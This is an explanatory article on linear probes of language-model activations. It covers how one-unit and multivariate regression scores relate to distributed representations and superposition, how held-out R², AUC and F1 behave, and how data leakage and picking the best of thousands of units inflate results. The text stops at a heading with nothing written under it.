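# Single-neuron and multivariate linear probes: what per-unit regression scores show about distributed representations in language models

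## Probes, units and distributed representations

A linear probe is a regression or classifier that predicts a property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Researchers use probes to find out what information is present inside a model, such as the tense of a verb or the year a historical figure died. They can fit one probe to all the numbers in a layer together, or fit a separate probe to each number and get a score for each. Whether one high score is evidence that the model keeps the information in that place, or low scores everywhere are evidence that the information is spread out, depends on what the probed numbers are and on what "spread out" means.

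### How a text becomes a vector

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words ("running" may become "run" and "ning"). It converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention heads bring information from earlier tokens into each token's vector. As a result, "game" ends up with one vector in a text about sport and another in a text about poaching, an example from *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (Nastase, Zada and colleagues, 2026). The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each token's vector separately. The model uses the vector at the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token.

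An activation vector is the list of numbers at one point in this process for one token, and a unit is one coordinate of that list. Two kinds of activation vector matter for probing, and results on one do not necessarily hold for the other.

The residual stream is the running sum of everything that the layers so far have put out. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as

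r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where a⁽ⁱ⁾ is the output of attention in layer i, m⁽ⁱ⁾ is the output of the MLP, and r⁽⁰⁾ is the token's starting vector. Every layer reads its input from this sum and adds its output to it.

MLP activations sit inside the feed-forward block. In the models that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, the block takes a normalised copy x of the residual stream, multiplies it by a weight matrix W, adds constants b, and applies a nonlinear function σ to each resulting number separately:

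h = σ(Wx + b)

The numbers in h are the MLP activations. A second matrix projects them back to the width of the residual stream, which gives the m⁽ⁱ⁾ of the sum above. The architecture distinguishes the coordinates of h because σ acts on each one separately, and nothing comparable distinguishes those of the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) therefore typically reserves the word "neuron" for coordinates that the architecture distinguishes in this way. In this strict sense, MLP units are neurons but residual-stream units are not.

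### One unit at a time, or all together

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 37,539 historical figures, who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, through the Llama-2 models and saved the residual stream at the last token of each name. In the smallest of these models, with 7 billion parameters, every layer gives 4,096 residual-stream units per name. A multivariate probe takes them all as joint predictors of the year of death:

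ŷ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆

With so many weights, a regression can memorise much of its training data. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore used ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, and scored the probe on names held out of the fit. Their measure, the out-of-sample R², is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average year in the training data, and negative for worse ones. Three fifths of the way through the layers, the probe reached 0.785 for years of death, 0.788 for the release dates of songs, films and books, and 0.564 for the dates of news headlines. A more flexible probe with its own hidden layer did worse on all three, so a weighted sum seems to recover about as much as a small network can.

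A one-unit probe keeps a single predictor:

ŷ = b + wxⱼ

Fitting this regression separately for each unit j from 1 to 4,096 gives 4,096 unit scores. The multivariate score measures how well the whole layer predicts the year, but it doesn't show which units the prediction depends on. The unit scores show which units predict the year individually, but they miss any predictive power that units have only in combination.

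Researchers have looked for representations of years both in single units and in linear subspaces. *The Other Mind* (2025) compares each MLP unit's activation on inputs of the form "Year: 1-5-2-5" with its activation on "Number: 1-5-2-5", for the thousand values from 1525 to 2524, and divides the difference by its spread. A unit can score well on this contrast between years and plain numbers without distinguishing 1525 from 2524. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) describes a search for a year variable in a small linear subspace of the residual stream, spanned by a few directions that can each involve every unit.

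Gurnee and Tegmark also examined single MLP units whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the trained probe. One of them, unit 3610 in layer 19, has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The probe's score of 0.788 is an R², and an ordinary correlation of 0.77 corresponds to an R² of only about 0.59. Even this conversion is rough, since the paper plots such units with rank correlations. Gurnee and Tegmark treat the performance of individual neurons as a lower bound on how far the model represents time, and that of the trained probe as an approximate upper bound. The gap between the two could come from a few more units of the same kind, from hundreds of weak ones, or from sums in which no single term is very informative.

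### Four arrangements behind one word

"Distributed" normally means that the information is not all in one unit. Many arrangements fit this definition, but it excludes the case where a single dedicated unit's activation rises with the year and no other unit depends on the year. Gurnee and colleagues found MLP units that come close to being dedicated to the language or source of a text. One is active on French. Another, in a model with a billion parameters, is active on the word "return" only when the surrounding text is code in the programming language Go. They add that it is extremely hard to prove that a unit is dedicated. The French unit also fires on French names in other contexts, and a random sample of text will usually miss a trigger that is rare enough.

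A small group of units can jointly represent a property such as the year. One unit might be active for antiquity, another for the Middle Ages and another for the twentieth century, or one unit might represent the century and another the decade. Gurnee and colleagues describe analogues of both. Their probes for athletes found separate units for separate sports, so "athlete" is a union of narrower categories. They suggest that a category such as "living female soccer player" is more naturally an intersection of three units, one for each attribute. Each unit in such a group has a clear meaning, but none predicts the whole property well.

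The same signal can also be present in many units, which is called redundancy. If a thousand units all rise with the year, each with some noise of its own, then many different subsets predict the year about equally well, and removing a probe's best unit barely reduces its accuracy. Methods that look for the smallest adequate set of units tend to hide redundancy. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a probe restricted to a few units may miss important neurons because they duplicate others. Neuroscientists test for redundancy directly by measuring how information grows with the size of the population. Growth slower than the number of neurons indicates redundancy, proportional growth indicates independent contributions, and faster growth indicates that neurons jointly carry information that they don't carry individually. *Efficient population coding of naturalistic whisker motion in the ventro-posterior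 medial thalamus* applies this test to recordings of neurons that respond to whisker movement and finds roughly proportional growth.

The remaining possibility is a signal that can be read only from a combination of units. The year might be the difference between two units that both fluctuate strongly for other reasons, so that neither predicts it well alone but the pair does. The closest case that Gurnee and colleagues document is the phrase "social security". Three MLP units in the same layer are active on the phrase and mostly inactive when either word appears without the other, but each also fires on many unrelated inputs, sometimes more strongly. Their sum separates "social security" from every other observed token combination almost perfectly.

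The example is impure in a way that matters for unit scores. When Gurnee and colleagues tested units only on a phrase and on its two words in other pairings, they found many individual units that discriminated almost perfectly. They found the unrelated triggers when they tested the units on a much larger body of text. Such a unit therefore looks dedicated until it is tested on a broad dataset, where it looks like one term in a sum.

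### Superposition and polysemantic units

A unit that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. One polysemantic MLP unit in Gurnee and colleagues' smallest model fires on "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other things. Across 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe", so someone who looked only at those 20 would mistake the unit for a detector of German words.

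The leading explanation for such units is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly so. A model can therefore give each feature its own direction if it lets the directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks that had to compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. When a network had two dimensions for five features that were active most of the time, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored additional ones along overlapping directions, because two features were seldom active at once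 and a nonlinearity at the output could remove the small errors.

Superposition makes polysemantic units unavoidable, because in a layer with many more features than units, some units must respond to several features. Units can also be polysemantic without superposition, and the essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two ideas. For example, if two features in a layer of two units lie along the diagonals, both units respond to both features, even though each feature could have had its own unit.

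In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) argues that discussions of distributed representations conflate superposition with composition, in which independent features such as colour and shape each have their own unit and combine to describe an object. Of the four arrangements, the small group corresponds to composition and the combination to superposition, while copying corresponds to neither. Olah's examples, which come from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, also show that a multivariate probe can mislead both when it succeeds and when it fails. If a code has one unit for every pairing of colour and shape, a linear probe for "red" succeeds by adding up the units for red circles, red squares and so on, although nothing in the code stands for red itself. If four on-off units represent sixteen coloured shapes as four-digit binary numbers, they identify the object completely, but a linear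 probe fails for most colours and shapes.

### From connectionism to single neurons in language models

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted local and distributed codes in *Distributed Representations*, a founding text of connectionism (the study of cognition through networks of simple units). A local representation uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities. They argued that distributed representations are more efficient. If each of n units responds to a zone of radius r in a space of k dimensions, the accuracy with which the units jointly locate a point is proportional to nrᵏ⁻¹. Doubling the radius in a six-dimensional space therefore makes the code 32 times more accurate, even though each unit's response is less specific. They noted that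 this works only if few features are present at once. Elhage and colleagues found superposition in their networks under the same condition in 2022.

Neuroscientists had been having the same argument about brains. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds to one highly specific thing, to a joke Jerome Lettvin told students in 1969 about a surgeon who removed a patient's memory of his mother by cutting out the right cells. Horace Barlow proposed a serious version in 1972. He held that perception depends on a few active neurons in a very large and mostly silent population, according to *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World*. Later recordings from epilepsy patients revealed the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", which responded to different pictures of the actress. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help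 Us Understand Cognition*, it also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow.

Population coding is at the other end, with the pooled activity of many neurons carrying the information. The standard example in *Toward Reflective Spiking Neural Networks Exploiting Memristive Devices* is the motor cortex of monkeys, where each neuron is tuned to a direction of arm movement but only the pool gives the direction in which the monkey is about to move. Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues (2019) compare local, dense and sparse codes in *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*. N neurons can distinguish at most N situations with a local code and Mᴺ with a dense code, where every neuron takes part every time and has M levels of activity, but the dense code causes cross-talk. A sparse code, which uses a different small subset of neurons for each situation, is a compromise between the two.

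Neuroscientists have since come to emphasise populations of neurons and "mixed selectivity", the tendency of single neurons to respond to combinations of variables. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, suggest that at least some neurons that appear selective have mixed selectivity, but experimenters have not tested them in enough contexts to reveal it. The "social security" units closely resemble these neurons.

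Both camps have followers in research on language models. Nastase and colleagues regard the models as population codes in the connectionist tradition, in which no single unit holds a cleanly interpretable concept. Arora and colleagues report that about 200 MLP neurons suffice for near-perfect control of whether a model with 8 billion parameters makes its verbs agree with their subjects. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first is a view of how models represent language in general and the second is a measurement on a single grammatical task. Although 200 neurons are very few for a model of that size, they are still a group, and the number alone does not show whether they have different roles, are redundant or matter only in sum.

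Arora and colleagues could intervene on the model and watch its output change, but a researcher who has fitted 4,096 one-unit probes to the year of an event has only a score for each unit. Can those scores distinguish a single dedicated unit from a small group of units, or a signal copied across many units from one that exists only in their combination?

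## Fitting and scoring a probe on one unit

A unit score is the held-out performance of a regression whose only predictor is that unit's activation. The score depends on which token the researcher takes the activation from, how they split the texts, and which measure of fit they report. The same unit can score 0.64 under one set of choices and below zero under another.

### From texts to one number per unit

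The researcher runs every text in a labelled dataset through the model and saves the activation vectors at one layer. The model produces a vector for every token, but the regression uses one value per text, so the researcher must choose one token or average over several. The last token is the standard choice for models that read from left to right, because attention at that position covers the whole input, as *Beyond Language* (2026) notes. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) compares the last token with the mean over all tokens at each layer. Averaging makes most sense for properties of long texts or whole collections. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) averages over many batches of text to get one vector per language at each layer.

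The choice matters a lot for units that respond to single words. If a unit has an activation of 10 on one word of a 20-token sentence and 0 elsewhere, its mean is 0.5, and its last-token value is 0 unless that word comes last. Small changes to the input can also affect a probe's performance. In the largest Llama-2 model, Gurnee and Tegmark's probes predicted the dates of news headlines notably better from a full stop added after the headline than from the headline's own last token. Their probes performed worse when ten random tokens were placed before a name.

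These steps yield a table with one row per text, one column per unit, and one column for the property. The researcher fits the probe to some of the rows and scores it on the rest. In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher splits the rows into k parts and holds out each part in turn, so every text gets a prediction from a probe fitted without it.

### Slope, intercept and in-sample R²

A one-unit probe predicts ŷ = b + wx, where x is the unit's activation. Least squares chooses the slope w and the intercept b that minimise the sum of squared errors on the training rows:

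w = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

b = ȳ − wx̄

Here x̄ and ȳ are the training means. Suppose a unit has activations of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the names of four people who died in 1900, 1940, 1920 and 1960. The means are 2.5 and 1930. The numerator of w is 80 and the denominator is 5, so the slope is 16 years per unit of activation and the intercept is 1890. The probe predicts 1906, 1922, 1938 and 1954, and its squared errors sum to 720. Predicting the mean of 1930 for everyone gives a sum of 2000. The in-sample R² is therefore 1 − 720/2000 = 0.64.

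The correlation between activation and year in this example is 80/√(5 × 2000) = 0.8, and its square is also 0.64. This always happens. Write Sxy for the numerator of w, Sxx for its denominator and Syy for the squared deviations of the years from their mean. The smallest possible sum of squared errors is Syy − Sxy²/Sxx, so

R² = 1 − (Syy − Sxy²/Sxx)/Syy = Sxy²/(Sxx·Syy) = r²

The last expression is symmetric in x and y, so regressing the activation on the year gives the same R² of 0.64, although the slope is different (0.04 per year). In-sample R² therefore can't distinguish the unit predicting the year from the year predicting the unit. Because R² here is the squared correlation, a researcher can also score thousands of units at once by computing correlations.

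The identity holds only under narrow conditions. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, traces it to the equations that define the least-squares fit, which make the errors on the training data uncorrelated with the fitted values. This condition fails on new data or when the fit includes a ridge penalty.

### Held-out R² and why it can be negative

On held-out rows the usual measure is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ_train)²

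where both sums run over the held-out texts and ȳ_train is the training mean. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, describe it as a comparison between two predictive models, one that uses the predictor and one that ignores it. Its upper limit is 1, and it has no lower limit.

For three more names with activations of 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, the probe predicts death years of 1914, 1930 and 1946. The actual years are 1920, 1910 and 1960. The probe's squared errors add up to 632, compared with 1,400 for guessing 1930 every time, so the out-of-sample R² is 0.55.

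In-sample R² can't fall below zero, because a least-squares fit is never worse than a flat line at the mean. Held-out R² can be negative, because part of the fitted slope reflects chance patterns in the training rows, which add error to predictions on new rows.

Leaving out one name at a time shows how large this effect can be. This doesn't require refitting the line, because the held-out error for text i equals its in-sample error divided by 1 − hᵢ, where the leverage hᵢ measures how far the text pulls the line towards itself. With one predictor, hᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)²/Sxx. In the four-name example, the outer names have a leverage of 0.7, so their errors grow from 6 years to 20. The inner names have a leverage of 0.3, so their errors grow from 18 years to about 26. The score drops from 0.64 to 0.40 when the baseline is the mean of the other three names. Tipton uses a stricter baseline, the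 mean of all the names including the one left out, which gives a score of −0.06. The two baselines hardly differ when there are thousands of texts.

With this stricter baseline, Tipton derived the share of variance that a predictor must truly explain before its expected leave-one-out R² reaches zero. For one predictor with evenly spread activations, the formula simplifies to 3/n − 2/n², or about 3% for 100 texts. A unit with no relation to the property should score around −0.03 on those texts. Outliers raise the threshold because a few texts with extreme activations dominate the slope. If outliers halve what Tipton calls the design efficiency, the threshold for a weak unit rises to nearly 5%. This probably affects MLP units whose activations are close to zero on most texts and large on a few. A slightly negative score in a small dataset therefore doesn't rule out a weak but real relationship.

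Researchers also differ in how they combine folds. Hawinkel and colleagues distinguish pooling, which sums the squared errors of all folds before dividing, from averaging, which computes an R² in each fold and takes the mean. The study of multilingual models averages over five folds. Averaging is riskier with small folds, because if the held-out texts in one fold have nearly the same year, the denominator of its R² is tiny and that fold can pull the mean far below zero.

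### Why squared correlation is more forgiving

Some papers report the squared correlation between held-out predictions and true values and call it R². For a one-unit probe, this discards almost everything learned in training. The predictions are b + wx, and correlation ignores the intercept b and the size of the slope w, while squaring removes the slope's sign. Within a single held-out set, the score therefore equals the squared correlation between the raw activation x and the property.

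The squared correlation can be 1 even when the predictions have the wrong order or scale, as two variations on the example with three held-out names show. In both, the predictions are still 1914, 1930 and 1946. If the true years are 1946, 1930 and 1914, the predicted order is reversed. The squared correlation is 1, but the out-of-sample R² is −3. If the true years are 1926, 1930 and 1934, the order is right but the predicted differences are four times too large. The squared correlation is again 1, but R² is −8.

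A perfect correlation with the wrong scale still means that the unit orders these texts correctly, which is enough for some questions. A reversed sign is a more serious problem because it means that the relationship in the training data did not hold for these texts. Reporting both the correlation and R² helps distinguish a unit with no signal from one whose signal has shifted. For example, *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) used full-layer probes to predict the logarithm of numbers in scientific papers and found a correlation of 0.71 and an R² of 0.51. The square of 0.71 is about 0.50, close to the reported R², so these predictions had roughly the right scale.

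### Yes-or-no labels

For a label such as "this text is French", logistic regression replaces the straight line with a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + wx))

Researchers usually score such a probe by AUC or F1. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen French text gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen other text, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. Because p always rises or always falls with x, a one-unit probe has the same AUC as the raw activation, or 1 minus that value if p falls. AUC drops below 0.5 if the direction learned in training reverses on held-out texts. Like correlation, AUC does not depend on the activation's scale.

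F1 requires a threshold, which the researcher sets on the training data. The score is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives on the held-out data. Suppose that 10 of 100 texts are French and that a unit exceeds its threshold on 8 of them and on 4 of the 90 non-French texts. F1 is 16/22, or 0.73. If there were 990 non-French texts instead, and the unit's activations on them were distributed in the same way, it would exceed its threshold on 44 of them. F1 would drop to 0.26, but AUC wouldn't change. F1 scores are not comparable between datasets with different shares of positive texts. AUC scores are, but AUC can be very high even for a unit whose positives are mostly false.

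### Keeping related texts together

Held-out texts are a weak test if they closely resemble the training texts. Suppose a unit responds to the name Stephen King, and the dataset contains many of his books. A random split puts some of them in the training set and some in the held-out set. The fitted line captures roughly when King published and predicts the held-out titles well, but the score measures how the unit responds to one author's name. A grouped split prevents this by keeping all rows that share an author, entity, word or template in the same set. Gurnee and Tegmark split their songs, films and books by creator, and their New York locations by complex, so that all the buildings of one university stay together.

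Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much of each score the spelling of the names could explain. Garg trained regressions only on counts of two- to four-character fragments of the names, using Gurnee and Tegmark's splits. These regressions predicted the death years of historical figures with an R² of 0.60, but reached only 0.16 for songs, films and books, possibly because all the works by some creators were left out of the training data. Leaving out whole groups does not always keep the score this low, however. The R² for New York was still 0.33, plausibly because names in different complexes share borough names and street numbers.

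One of Garg's tests on true and false statements shows whether a classifier has memorised its training data. The training statements placed cities in countries, and the test statements repeated every city-country pair with "not" inserted and the label flipped. A classifier that used only fragments of the wording scored 0.35, below the chance level of 0.5, because it had memorised pairs whose labels were now wrong. If the test statements had kept the original labels, the same memorisation would have looked like knowledge of geography.

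Templates cause a similar problem. Yuchi and colleagues asked models which of two numbers was larger, always in the same wording, and their probes recovered the size of the numbers with a median error of 2.3%, compared with 19% on scientific papers. They attribute the lower error to overfitting to very specific prompt formats. Probes trained on both ordinary and scientific notation had an R² above 0.998, but probes trained on one notation and tested on the other had an R² of 0.56 or 0.34, depending on which notation they were trained on.

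These examples involve probes with many predictors, which can memorise far more than a one-unit probe, whose fit is a line with two parameters. A one-unit probe can still have the same problem, because the unit itself may detect a name or a phrase. The right grouping depends on the claim. For example, a split by author tests whether a score extends to new authors, and a split by century tests the same for new centuries.

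### Places, dates and individual neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark's 2023 study shows how much the results of these tests can differ. It covered the coordinates of places in the world, the United States and New York City, as well as the three sets of dates. To test generalisation, they removed one country, state, borough, century, decade or year at a time from the training data. They scored the result by proximity error, the share of all entities whose predicted positions are closer to the target's true position than the target's own predicted position is. Random guessing gives 0.5, and lower is better. The table lists their results alongside Garg's spelling scores.

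| Dataset | Full-layer R², 7B model | Full-layer R², 70B model | R² from spelling alone (Garg) | Proximity error, 7B: block in training → block held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.07 → 0.17 |
| US places | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.14 → 0.19 |
| New York places | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 → 0.47 |
| Historical figures | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.13 → 0.13 |
| Songs, films, books | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.15 → 0.16 |
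| Headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.26 → 0.26 |

Holding out whole countries matters because a model might have a separate feature for each country and no representation of latitude. A probe could then score well by weighting each feature by its country's latitude, and the map would exist only in the probe's weights. Gurnee and Tegmark found that their probes put held-out countries in roughly the right direction but at the wrong absolute position. They took this as weak evidence that the model itself represents space.

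Gurnee and Tegmark searched for single MLP neurons aligned with the trained probe. They projected the saved residual-stream vectors onto the input or output weights of the best-aligned neurons, without fitting a regression to each neuron. Several of these projections tracked place or date across different kinds of entity, and Gurnee and Tegmark called the neurons space neurons and time neurons. Neuron 3610 in layer 19, with its correlation of 0.77, is one of them.

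The 0.77 is the score of a projection onto a neuron's weights, which is a weighted sum of all 4,096 residual-stream units, whereas one-unit probing scores a single unit. If the weights are input weights, this sum is what enters the neuron before the nonlinearity, and the MLP activation after it could have a different score. The search also finds only neurons aligned with the probe, so it can't show how many others carry information about time. Still, the model learned these weights by predicting text, with no dates as labels, so the direction can't be an artifact of fitting the probe.

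Later work has mostly challenged what the full-layer scores mean. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) replaced the model's activations with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear with. Probes on averages of these vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for world places and 0.42 to 0.57 for death years. Llama-2 scored higher mostly by placing people in the right century and places in the right country. The century alone accounts for nearly all the variation in death years, with an R² that rounds to 1.00. Within centuries, the correlation between Llama-2's predictions and the true years was only 0.12.

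Barenholtz also held out larger blocks. When a whole continent was missing from the training data, every representation had a negative R². When a fifth of the death years were missing, Llama-2 had an R² of 0.19. The two studies used different measures and different blocks, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the earlier one on held-out countries. R² penalizes a prediction with the right relative position but the wrong absolute one more than proximity error does. Together, the results support a coarse sorting by region and period much better than a detailed map or timeline. For New York, the larger model barely beats spelling and the smaller one does worse, so the scores are not evidence of a city map.

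### What a straight line misses

A unit can depend strongly on a property and still score zero if the relationship isn't linear. Suppose a unit's activation is 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4 for the years 1985, 2005, 2025, 2045 and 2065. The fall in the first half cancels the rise in the second, so the fitted slope and R² are both zero. The score also depends on the range of the data. With only the first three years, the same unit has an in-sample R² of 0.92.

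The two directions of prediction are no longer symmetric here. A curve fitted to the year predicts the activation perfectly, but no function of the activation recovers the year, because the activation is 4 for both 1985 and 2065. A more flexible one-unit probe would therefore still fail to predict the year, though it would succeed at predicting the distance from 2025.

*The Other Mind* reports a pattern of this kind in several models. Among the MLP units that respond more to years than to plain numbers, the average activation of the top thousand is lowest at a particular year and rises on both sides. In one layer of a 72-billion-parameter model, the logarithm of the distance from 2025 accounts for 76% of the variance in activation for past years. This doesn't establish that any single unit has a U-shaped response, because averaging some units that rise towards the past with others that rise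 towards the future could produce the same pattern.

A unit that responds to only one period can have a low R² even if it detects that period perfectly. Suppose a dataset is spread evenly over ten centuries, and a unit is on for one century and off otherwise. Its R² for the year is 0.27 if it perfectly detects the last century but 0.003 if it perfectly detects the fifth, because people from the middle of the range have almost the same average year as everyone else. Ranking units by R² would therefore place the fifth-century detector among the uninformative units.

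Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, found evidence that language models represent dates in a way that makes such losses likely. Modell's probe searches for the smooth functions of the year that weighted sums of residual-stream units predict best, rather than taking the year itself as a fixed target. Using the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books, Modell found several such functions in the smallest Llama-2 model, some of which could be predicted better than the date itself. After a rotation that made them easier to interpret, the functions roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. Dates in this model lie along a curve that bends through several dimensions, and a regression on the raw year captures one projection of it. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives curves of this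 type from the statistics of text and argues that their extra dimensions make dates easy for linear probes to decode.

The same problem arises with categories. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) recorded how strongly units in four language models responded to texts on different topics or with different emotions. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the hidden state between layers, which are strictly residual-stream units. For each category, a unit's activations followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and the units most associated with a category often had distinct distributions for different categories. In one unit of a Llama model, typical science and technology stories produced activations near the centre of the unit's range for that category. Stories closer to business produced activations towards the upper end, and stories with elements of sport or world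 news produced activations towards the lower end.

Haider and colleagues assign a category to a range of activation, the category's mean plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations, which covers about 99% of a normal distribution. A standard one-unit probe can't represent such a range, because its prediction either always rises or always falls as the activation increases. Suppose that three equally common categories have means of −3, 0 and 3 on a unit, each with a standard deviation of 1. The AUC for the middle category against the other two is exactly 0.5, while a rule that predicts the middle category for activations between −1.5 and 1.5 has an F1 of 0.87.

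Haider and colleagues tested the ranges by setting units' activations to zero, either everywhere or only inside the range for one news topic. In GPT-2, both versions cut accuracy on the targeted topic by more than 80 percentage points. Accuracy on the other topics fell by 16 points when they zeroed whole units and by 6 when they zeroed only the range. In the Llama model, accuracy on the other topics fell by 66 and 48 points, so the ranges there overlapped far too much to isolate a topic. The overlap was also greater among units with a weaker association to the category, which make up most of a layer. A probe with bins or two thresholds would therefore score well on some units that a straight line misses, but its extra parameters can fit noise, and many other units would still score low.

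## Choosing the best unit among thousands

A one-unit probe has only two parameters, so it hardly overfits on a few hundred texts. But picking the highest score from 4,096 such probes can overfit badly. Each score reflects both signal and luck, so the highest scores tend to be inflated by luck. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they search brain scans for responsive voxels (small cubes of tissue). They call it circular analysis or "double dipping", which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes as using the same data twice, first to characterise the variables and then to draw inferences from them.

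### The best of 4,096 uninformative units

Suppose a researcher has 500 dated texts, and none of the 4,096 units in a layer carries information about the dates. Each unit's correlation with the dates will still vary around zero by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√500, or 0.045. A unit chosen in advance would have a correlation above 0.09 or below −0.09 about one time in twenty.

The largest of 4,096 such correlations behaves very differently. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, derived its distribution for large samples. With n texts and p independent units, n times the largest squared correlation is approximately

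2 ln p − ln(ln p)

plus a random term that averages almost exactly zero. For 4,096 units this is 16.64 − 2.12 = 14.52. Dividing by 500 gives an in-sample R² of 0.029, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.17. In one search out of twenty, the best correlation would be about 0.20 or higher. A search through 32 layers of this size covers 131,072 units, and the formula gives 21.10, so the typical best R² is 0.042 and the typical best correlation is just over 0.20.

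Searching 32 times as many units raises the best correlation only slightly because it depends on the logarithm of p. The number of texts matters much more. With 100 texts, the best uninformative unit in a single layer would have a correlation of about 0.37. With the 37,539 historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark used, it would be about 0.02, an R² of 0.0004. Selection bias in one-unit scores is therefore negligible for a dataset of that size but serious for a few hundred hand-labelled texts. The bias also grows quickly when the researcher selects a group of units. Under the same approximation, the squared correlations of the best units add, so the best ten of 4,096 uninformative units would jointly reach an R² of about 0.2 on 500 texts.

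Real units are correlated with each other, so there are fewer independent opportunities for a high correlation to arise by chance, and the maximum is lower. If the 4,096 units were 64 distinct units, each repeated 64 times, the best correlation would be about 0.12. Weaker dependence lowers the maximum much less. Fan, Shao and Zhou simulated 1,000 predictors, half of them correlated with each other at 0.8, and found that the maximum did not depend very strongly on these correlations.

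Outliers can have the opposite effect. Fan, Shao and Zhou warn that the maximum is sensitive to heavy-tailed data, and many MLP units have heavy-tailed activations. If the dates have outliers too, a single ancient text that happens to activate such a unit strongly can produce a high correlation by itself. The formula is therefore useful for checking the order of magnitude, but a researcher with real activations needs a benchmark computed from them. For yes-or-no labels, where an ordinary correlation is a poor measure of fit, *Guarding against Spurious Discoveries in High Dimensions* (2015) extends the same approach to logistic and similar regressions.

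### Why cross-validation leaves the bias in

Cross-validation corrects for fitting each probe's slope and intercept, but not for choosing the best of 4,096 probes. In the example with 500 texts, leaving out one text at a time lowers each unit's R² by only about 2/n, or 0.004. A typical uninformative unit falls from 0.002 to −0.002, and the best-scoring unit falls from 0.029 to 0.025. On new texts, the best-scoring unit's expected R² is about −0.029, because its fitted slope adds as much error as it seemed to remove in the original data.

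Scores on the held-out texts can't show whether the best unit's correlation is due to chance, because we used the same texts to select it. The unit with the best cross-validated score is the one whose chance correlation over the whole dataset happened to hold up across the folds.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured how misleading the best of many cross-validated scores can be. They simulated datasets of 40 samples with 6,000 random features and no difference between the two classes, so every classifier had a true error rate of 50%. For each dataset, they tried many settings of a classifier and kept the one with the lowest cross-validated error. The selected setting appeared to have an error below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets with one type of classifier and in 38% with another, but it did no better than chance on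 new data. For the second type, Varma and Simon had correctly reselected the features within every fold, so choosing between settings was enough to create the bias.

A test set can also look separate without being independent. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues used all the scanning runs to select voxels that responded differently between experimental conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd runs and tested it on the even ones. The classifier identified which of two tasks a person was doing with over 90% accuracy, but it did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers. When they selected the voxels using independent data, accuracy for the task fell to chance. Accuracy for the type of object people were looking at fell to about 75%, so that part of the finding was real but exaggerated. Of the 134 brain-imaging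 papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one analysis with this flaw.

The size of the bias depends on where the leak occurs. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* distinguishes a severe form, in which researchers search for candidate features on the complete dataset, from a milder form, in which they search on the training data but pick the best candidate set by its validation score. Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, found the same order of severity in simulations with pure noise. Selecting features on the pooled data inflated accuracy much more than tuning the classifier on it. Doing both on the pooled data still visibly inflated accuracy with 1,000 samples, even with only 50 features to choose from.

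### Scoring the winner fairly

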